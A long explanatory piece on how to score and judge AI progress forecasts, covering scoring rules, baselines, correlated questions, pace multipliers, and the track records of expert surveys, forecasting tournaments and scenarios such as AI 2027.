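If the results are uncertain by a factor of two, they wouldn't be enough to distinguish the curves after four months. They would slightly favor one curve after eight months, and the difference would be clear after a year. One disappointing model would therefore be weak evidence of a slowdown, but a year in which no leading company got past 80 hours would be strong evidence.

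That holds only if the test can measure horizons well above 80 hours. None of the tasks in version 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, so its results would have flattened even if AI had kept improving at the same rate. Forecasters also need to check which models are missing. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon, and warned against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A gap of several months between points on the chart may only mean that METR's staff were busy.

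A slowdown could also affect only some kinds of work. Companies have improved AI at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers and works best when software can check them. Newsroom America reports that this method is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Ge and colleagues' idea of a technique with diminishing returns might therefore still apply to that work, even though their curve failed on METR's tasks.

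Naam argues that something like this is already visible. At 80% success, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though with very different horizons, so slower growth on real work would be surprising in a way that shorter horizons alone would not, because it would widen the gap between test results and ordinary work every month. Four months of data from one company can't establish a slower trend, but a forecaster who uses METR's doubling time to predict when AI will do whole jobs should be prepared to explain the difference in growth.

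## Scoring forecasts that are few, related and unfinished

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number, which people can average over many forecasts. AI forecasters have few resolved questions, and many of those depend on the same trend. The most important questions are still open.

### Three scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

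Brier = (p − y)²

A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Some tournaments double the score or reverse its sign, so readers need to know which version was used.

The *log score*, measured in *nats*, is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't.

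For a date or another number, forecasters can use the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the event will have happened by date x, y is the date when it does happen, and the term in square brackets is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The formula takes the Brier score of "it will have happened by x" for every date x and adds them up. Someone who gives 2028 and 2032 a 50% chance each scores 1 year if the event comes in 2032 and 5 years if it comes in 2036. For a forecast of a single date, the CRPS is the size of the miss, so a forecast of 2030 would score 2 years and 6 years in those two cases. If a forecaster gives some probability to "never", the sum needs an end date, such as 2100, because the score would otherwise be infinite.

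In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain that all three rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Suppose Farid believes an event has a 70% chance. If he says 70%, his expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If he says 100%, it is 0.30, which is worse because lower Brier scores are better. If the rule used the absolute error instead of the squared error, his expected score would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so he would do better by exaggerating.

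Proper scoring rules can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose two people consider 25 possible AI breakthroughs for next year. One gives each a 0.1% chance, the other gives each 10%, and one of them happens. The first person has a slightly better total Brier score (1.00 against 1.05, where lower is better), but the second has a clearly better total log score (4.8 against 6.9, where lower is also better), because the log score heavily penalises giving a very low probability to something that happens. AI has produced several surprises of this kind, so an organiser should choose the rule before the results come in.

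Prizes can also weaken the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football forecasting tournaments at the University of York. If only the winner gets a prize, players who are just behind near the end have a reason to give more extreme probabilities than they believe, because a lucky result could put them first. People who forecast AI may be tempted to do the same for public attention, since the public tends to remember whoever was most confidently right.

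### A score needs a baseline

In a town where it rains one day in ten, anyone can get a good-looking Brier score of 0.09 by forecasting a 10% chance of rain every day. On questions that could go either way, saying 50% every time gives 0.25. A simple rule like these is called a *baseline forecast*, and a forecaster shows skill only by beating it.

A *skill score* measures improvement over a baseline as 1 − (score ÷ baseline score). Someone who scores 0.08 in the dry town has improved on the baseline by 11%, while someone who scores 0.20 on the even questions has improved by 20%, despite the worse raw score. This comparison still isn't fair, because some sets of questions leave more room for skill than others. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions. To be compared fairly, two AI forecasters have to answer the same questions, preferably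 on the same day.

In AI, "the trend continues" is a harder baseline to beat than "no change", as METR's time horizons showed, and the public odds at the time may be harder still. The runner-up in MacKay's first tournament copied the bookmakers' odds and finished within 0.002 of the winner. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that AI systems can do the same when they are tested as forecasters. A market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 had been open since May 2023, so an AI system could have copied its odds.

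### How many questions it takes

Suppose one forecaster says 30% on every question, another says 20%, and 30% is the true chance. When an event happens, the first forecaster gains ln(30/20), or 0.405 nats, on the second. When it doesn't, the first loses ln(80/70), or 0.134 nats. The average gain per question is

0.3 × 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.134 ≈ 0.028 nats

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) shows how to interpret a forecaster's total log score. If the questions are independent, the total is the log of the probability the forecaster gave to the full set of outcomes. A lead of 3.0 nats therefore means that one forecaster gave that set 20 times the probability the other did, which should shift a reader's relative trust in the two by a factor of 20. If the lead grows by 0.028 nats a question, reaching 3.0 takes about 106 questions.

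| The rival says | Average gain per question | Questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.324 nats | 9 |
| 10% | 0.154 nats | 19 |
| 20% | 0.028 nats | 106 |
| 25% | 0.006 nats | 468 |

A short record can show that someone is badly wrong, but it can't rank two sensible forecasters. These figures are also averages, and even after 106 questions there is about a 13% chance that the forecaster who says 20% is ahead. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* says it takes about 100 questions to distinguish accurate forecasters from lucky ones, which looks about right for large differences in skill but too low for small ones. In the simulations in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, 100 questions were enough to detect a fairly large difference, at the usual standard of statistical significance, less than half the time. The 38 resolved questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament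 could therefore have shown only a very large gap between experts and superforecasters.

Luck matters even more when someone picks the top scorer from many forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same scores. The scores of the many weaker contestants varied more, and some of them were lucky enough to score higher than the best.

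When Aldous made every contestant in his model less accurate, the best ones won more often, though still less often than one might expect. The model also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, while real forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes. But hundreds of people have published AI forecasts, and whoever looks best after two years may not be among the most skilled.

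### When one surprise decides many questions

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. AI questions seldom are, because a new training method can raise the scores on ten benchmarks at once. Someone who had given each of those rises an 80% chance would then appear to have been right ten times, mostly because of one correct guess.

If the results of every pair of questions have the same correlation ρ, then n questions are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

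n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 50 questions are worth 50/15.7, or about three, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3, far short of the 106 needed above. The 0.3 is only an illustration, but even at 0.1 the 50 questions would be worth about eight.

This probably affects real surveys. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that helps track the view that automating AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities. That is a good reason to ask the questions, but one surprise about the pace of AI research could decide many of the answers.

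Organisers can do better by spreading questions over subjects that depend on different causes. Suppose they ask five questions on each of ten subjects, with a correlation of 0.3 within each subject and none between subjects. Each group of five is worth about 2.3 independent questions, so the 50 together are worth about 23. It would be hard to find ten subjects in AI that a general speed-up wouldn't affect. Asking again in later years also helps, to the extent that unexpected events differ from year to year.

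### What it means that AGI hasn't arrived

Each year without AGI provides some evidence about unfinished forecasts, because it was more likely under some than under others. Suppose two forecasters each think AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, one with a median of 4 years and the other with a median of 25. With a median of m years, the probability of having no AGI after t years is 2^(−t/m).

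| Years without AGI | Median 4 years | Median 25 years | Shift towards the later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 10 to 1 |

Two years without AGI should therefore hardly change how much a reader trusts either of them. It would take more than 20 years without AGI to shift the odds by 20 to 1 towards the later forecast. The arrival of AGI would be much stronger evidence. If it came exactly two years after they made their forecasts, the reader should shift towards the earlier forecast by about 4.7 to 1, which is more than eight years without AGI would shift them the other way.

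The same method works for real forecasts, in which the yearly chance isn't constant. In August, Lifland and colleagues published separate dates for the arrival of AI that automates coding. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. If the AI doesn't exist at the start of 2027, the reader learns almost nothing about which forecast is better, because both forecasters gave that outcome at least a 90% chance. If it doesn't exist in April 2030, the reader should multiply the odds favouring Lifland's forecast by slightly less than five, because Kokotajlo gave that outcome 10% and Lifland a little under 50%.

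The group changed its forecasts in November, but the August versions should stay on the record. Otherwise, someone could predict AGI "within three years" every year for a decade and only ever be judged on the latest forecast, whose deadline hasn't passed.

### The pace multiplier

None of these rules suits a scenario such as *AI 2027*, which describes one path in detail and attaches no probability to most of its steps. Its writers instead use a *pace multiplier*, which is actual progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted for the same period. A value of 1 means progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means half that pace.

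Suppose Greta writes a scenario at the start of 2026 and checks it at the end of the year. All the quantities she forecasts tend to grow exponentially, so she measures progress in doublings.

| Prediction | Start | Predicted | Actual | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 4 hours | 64 hours | 16 hours | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion | 1/2 = 0.5 |
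| Chips owned | 1 million | 4 million | 4 million | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| Data-centre power | 1 gigawatt | 4 gigawatts | 4 gigawatts | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| Largest training run | 1 unit | 4 units | 8 units | 3/2 = 1.5 |

If Greta had graded each prediction as a hit or a miss, the ones about time horizon and revenue would have been misses. The multiplier shows how far time horizon and revenue are behind the forecast, and she can use it to adjust the dates of her later predictions.

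But she first has to combine the five numbers. Their mean is 0.9 and their median is 1.0. Three of the five concern compute, so she might instead average those three first and then give ability, revenue and compute equal weight. That gives a mean of 0.72 and a median of 0.5. If her scenario has AGI arriving at the end of 2028, a pace of 0.9 would move that to spring 2029 and a pace of 0.5 to the end of 2031.

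The same choice affected the first grading of *AI 2027*, where seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged by category and 75–84% when they averaged over individual predictions. They preferred the lower figures because they are more uncertain about what a given amount of compute will achieve than about how much there will be.

The pace also depends on the unit. If Greta counted hours instead of doublings, the pace for her time horizon would be 12/60, or 0.2. An error in the starting value can also distort the pace. Suppose Greta also predicted that AI's help would raise programmers' speed from 1.4 to 1.8 times normal, but new studies suggest that the true figure was 1.2 at the start of the year and is 1.6 now. By the new figures, speed rose by 0.4, as she predicted, but measured from her original starting point of 1.4, it rose by only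 0.2, half of what she predicted. Lifland and colleagues had this problem with their own estimate of AI's help, and they note that it makes "pace" a less natural way to describe the result.

A pace multiplier isn't a proper score, and it gives Greta no credit for admitting doubt. Using it to adjust her later dates also assumes that a scenario that has run at half speed so far will keep doing so. That assumption could fail if her AGI date depends on a feedback loop, because the loop might start late and then run at full speed, or never start.

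### Scorecards that mislead

Most public scorecards for AI forecasts are simpler than any of this. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has an unusually transparent one. It has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. It would be impressive for events that each had a 10% chance and poor for events that each had an 80% chance. The State of AI Report similarly says that most of its predictions concern unlikely events and that a coin flip is the wrong comparison. Counting hits also hides differences between forecasters. Suppose two people predict the same ten events, one giving each event a 55% chance and the other 95%, and six happen. Both have six hits, but their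 total log scores, where lower is better, are 6.8 and 12.3, compared with 6.9 for someone who said 50% every time.

People who grade their own forecasts also have to decide the close cases. Of the State of AI Report's ten predictions from 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so the score is 20% if partial hits get no credit and 45% if they get half. The report tells readers to treat partial hits with suspicion and publishes a reason for every verdict. Outside graders can misjudge too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known essay that predicted AGI by 2027, sets a useful example by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

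Choosing which questions to score after the outcomes are known can produce almost any result. If half of someone's 40 predictions came true, an admirer can list ten hits and a critic ten misses. The choice can also distort a record unintentionally. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI and had found one hit among the five settled by August. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a low success rate among them is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general. Forecasters can also be tempted to drop a question they got wrong. Lifland and colleagues made their biggest error on a survey measure of public attention to AI, and they wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, but they still reported the miss.

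The Ledger leaves seven other predictions out of its count because they are still open. This favours whichever kind of result can come in first. Suppose Hana gives ten events a 60% chance each of happening by the end of 2030, and three have happened by the end of 2027. None of the others can count as a miss until 2030 ends, so counting only settled forecasts gives her three hits out of three. Across several forecasters, the bias can go the other way, because early dates for AGI can fail long before late ones can.

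Hana could avoid this by also stating, at the start, how likely each event was to happen by the end of each year. If she had given each of the ten a 30% chance by the end of 2027, she would have expected three to happen by then, and the seven that haven't happened would count as much as the three that have.

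## How expert surveys and forecasting tournaments have done

In surveys and tournaments, many people answer the same questions, so the results can show whether experts, superforecasters or the public tend to expect AI too early or too late. Most of these results are recent, and the main evidence for earlier decades is a collection of predictions that people happened to publish.

### Predictions since the 1950s

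*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong converted each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, so many of the forecasters must have been wrong by decades. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. It accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they looked much the same in how far ahead they had put AI. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to AI timelines.

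Repeatedly predicting that AI is the same number of years away suggests, but doesn't prove, that people choose a date close enough to be interesting and too far off to embarrass them. Someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and who learns nothing new, should also give the same number whenever they are asked. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same data, shows that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. But most of the forecasters made their predictions within twenty years of one another, so they may not have had much new evidence to respond to.

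The comparison between experts and non-experts has a worse problem. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the database has no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how people reached their predictions, and counted as experts everyone whose method was "expert authority" rather than, for instance, a model. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' field:

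| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, but they clearly differ. The difference removes the evidence that expertise has no effect on forecasts, but it doesn't show that expertise makes them more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, which would produce the same pattern.

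Published predictions also give a distorted picture of what researchers believed. The six earliest in the edited data all put AI closer than the whole set's median of 30 years, which AI Impacts (2015) calculates would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that when the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the 1970s, their median was fifty years, which would put human-level AI in the 2020s. The figure is rough because the survey apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years, but it suggests that the famous early optimists weren't typical of their field. Armstrong reduced each survey to its median answer, so Michie's 63 respondents count as a single prediction in the database.

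### Researchers' forecasts, milestone by milestone

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The surveys cover human-level AI and many smaller milestones, some of which were forecast for dates that have already passed.

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the researchers' forecasts for 32 of these milestones. The table gives the median year by which they thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The result in the last row is from 2026, and the others are Alexander's.

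| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for a simple algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no single right answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Handle phone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
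| Beat the best players of *StarCraft* | 2020 | 2025 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | by 2026 |

The researchers surveyed in 2016 did very well at first. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than their median forecast and six came later or were overdue. Only the *Angry Birds* milestone fell outside their 90% range.

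The 2022 survey used the same questions and did much worse. When Alexander graded it in 2023, nine milestones had come early and none on time or late. This count makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because the survey's earliest median was 2024 and so no milestone could have been late yet. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by the time they did.

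AI had already reached some of the milestones when the survey went out. An AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. Perhaps people assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do. That can't explain their forecasts for five more milestones, which ChatGPT reached, according to Alexander's judges, when it came out three months after the survey ended. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

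Alexander suspects that many researchers gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable. In both surveys, they put easy-sounding milestones about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if everyone had given the same number of years as before. If Alexander is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky that AI reached the medium-sounding milestones about when they said it would.

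The grading is also imprecise. Alexander calls it "hard and subjective", and the two sets of grades differ on whether AI could transcribe speech as well as a person by then. Judging a few milestones differently would change the 2016 tally of six against six, but the 2022 forecasts about poker and ChatGPT would still be wrong.

The surveys' best-known answers, about human-level AI, can't be scored yet, but they can be checked for consistency. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The first two columns of dates below should be about the same, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. The 2016 medians are from Alexander, and the later ones are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey.

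| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The question's wording changed the answer by more than the arrival of ChatGPT did, so a later score for "the experts' forecast" will depend heavily on which of the two dates people grade. Many respondents were specialists in fields such as computer vision and may never have thought about the question before.

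### The missed forecasts about mathematics

AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, published in 2026, contains one of the largest forecasting errors on record. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey instead of the expected thirty or so.

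The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, were more optimistic. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report wide disagreement, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 81% and another quarter at most 30%.

The panel's wording made the event easier, because help would have been enough. The two forecasts were also closer than their dates suggest. If the chance were the same every year, the panel's 60% by 2040 would mean about 6% a year, and the survey's median of 2054 about 2.4%. A solution in 2026 would have been a surprise on either forecast. The outcome should shift a reader's trust towards the panel by only about 2.5 to 1.

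Forecasters had some reason to think the timing of this kind of progress was hard to predict. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that needs only work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such problems.

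Todd had similarly thought that AI might do well on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, long before it had original ideas. The gap turned out to be short. AI's best score on FrontierMath rose from about 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, the same month AI solved the Millennium Prize problem. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

A few people did predict AI's advance in mathematics. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who did so in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but with so many public predictions about AI, somebody was likely to be right about mathematics. The AI researchers, the LEAP experts and Todd all underestimated how soon AI would have new mathematical ideas. They all missed the same development, so counting these as separate failures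 exaggerates how much one surprise shows about forecasting in general.

### Experts against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison, because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. They covered weapons, energy and climate technology as well as AI.

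The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks. The last column is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
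| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of school competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. To see how far this should change a reader's relative trust in them, suppose first that the questions are independent. The ratios can then be multiplied:

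2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence from only four questions.

But the questions aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that probably explains most of the four results. If the four count as a single question, the combined ratio is about 3 to 1, a typical ratio from the table. If the correlation between questions is 0.3, they count as about two independent questions, and the ratio is roughly 9 to 1. The true ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1, because all four questions were about what the same few companies' models could do.

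The experts' lead may also be partly due to optimism. On climate technology, a different set of experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this time the experts were less accurate. The median expert forecast that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. If specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, they will appear to be good forecasters whenever progress is rapid. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

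The typical participant failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better, and may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it still didn't beat the trend. This reflects badly on the forecasters, though less so on their forecasts about AI. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, where simple rules are hard to beat, but predicting no change would have been a terrible forecast for any of the four AI benchmarks.

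Other evidence also suggests that forecasters find AI harder than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. The site's forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on the ones about AI. Metaculus may have asked harder questions about AI, so the difference doesn't show that the subject is less predictable.

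The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by a further 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters, because both groups thought that far more likely.

### A year that enthusiasts predicted well

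The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast 2025. The 421 people who answered mostly came from its newsletter and its posts on X, and they took AI more seriously than almost anyone. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result |
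|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts' score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
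| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which the AI Digest added some weeks after the survey opened.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, some reasoning that scores usually climb quickly to about 90% once they pass the middle of the scale. In logits, this overestimate was about as large as their underestimate on OSWorld. The forecast for Cybench was the one clear miss. Some respondents had thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

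Respondents did worse on revenue, where the result was nearly double the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was already about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecaster's growth rate to that figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, which is still much too low. Many respondents had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

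Respondents overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. Some expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems, but it hardly moved. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents gave the question little thought and picked a small round number.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but the 30% forecast is informative because many respondents explained it. They argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, which Epoch AI thinks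 was right, but they overlooked how much it could help a novice with known ones. A fourth question, about AI's power to persuade, was thrown out because OpenAI dropped the category.

Overall, the forecasters did better on benchmarks than on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer for those effects. The benchmark results show that forecasting AI a year ahead wasn't hopeless, but they don't show that the forecasters had special skill, since people who expected rapid progress were bound to do well in a year of rapid progress.

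### LEAP's first outcomes

LEAP has a more carefully chosen panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, and it also surveys superforecasters and the public. Todd, who joined in August 2025, compared the panel's early forecasts and his own with what had happened by October 2026.

On FrontierMath, Todd forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. AI passed that score a year early. The AI Digest's readers, who answered more than half a year before Todd, had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. The panel made a much worse forecast despite having newer information.

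Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were also too low. Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast among experts, superforecasters and the public. The best AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd blames part of these errors on treating equal gains in percentage points as equal progress.

The panel's forecasts of AI use were also too low. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Superforecasters and the public made nearly the same forecast as the experts for METR's 80% time horizon, and AI had almost reached that level before the spring survey closed.

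These results may overstate how much the panel underestimated AI progress. Most of the questions are about the highest value reached by a certain date, so a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months early, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. Still, a forecast that is passed a year early was much too low, however the open questions resolve.

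Although forecasts of benchmark results tended to be too cautious, some other forecasts about AI were too aggressive. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* and found that it had predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd judges that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic output or employment by 2026.

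Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups, in LEAP's first survey and again in spring 2026, how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. Superforecasters now also expect some milestones sooner than experts do. Their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, while the experts' is 2030 and the public's is 2037. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did and were less accurate, but that result doesn't justify discounting the 2026 superforecasters as too cautious.

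## How named forecasters and scenarios have done

Many of the best-known AI forecasts come from individuals and small groups who wrote a scenario, published numbers or named a date in an interview. Few of them gave probabilities, so their grades depend heavily on what each grader counts as correct.

### *AI 2027* after its first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 part of their scenario in February 2026. Their overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace combines very different results:

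| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | about $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of METR's 80% time horizon | 66% or 104% of the predicted pace |
| Growth in AI's help with AI research | 17% of the predicted pace |
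| Growth in computing power | mostly on pace |

One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph the group published with the scenario contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model implied. A strict grader would use 66%, since the graph was the forecast readers saw.

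The overall figure also depends on the weights. The 65% counts each category equally, while counting each prediction equally would give 75–84%.

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August. It estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as its working figure. Some of the rise from its earlier figure came from leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Leaving them out is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it also removed a bad miss, so the rise doesn't show that AI progress sped up. Revenue clearly did run ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

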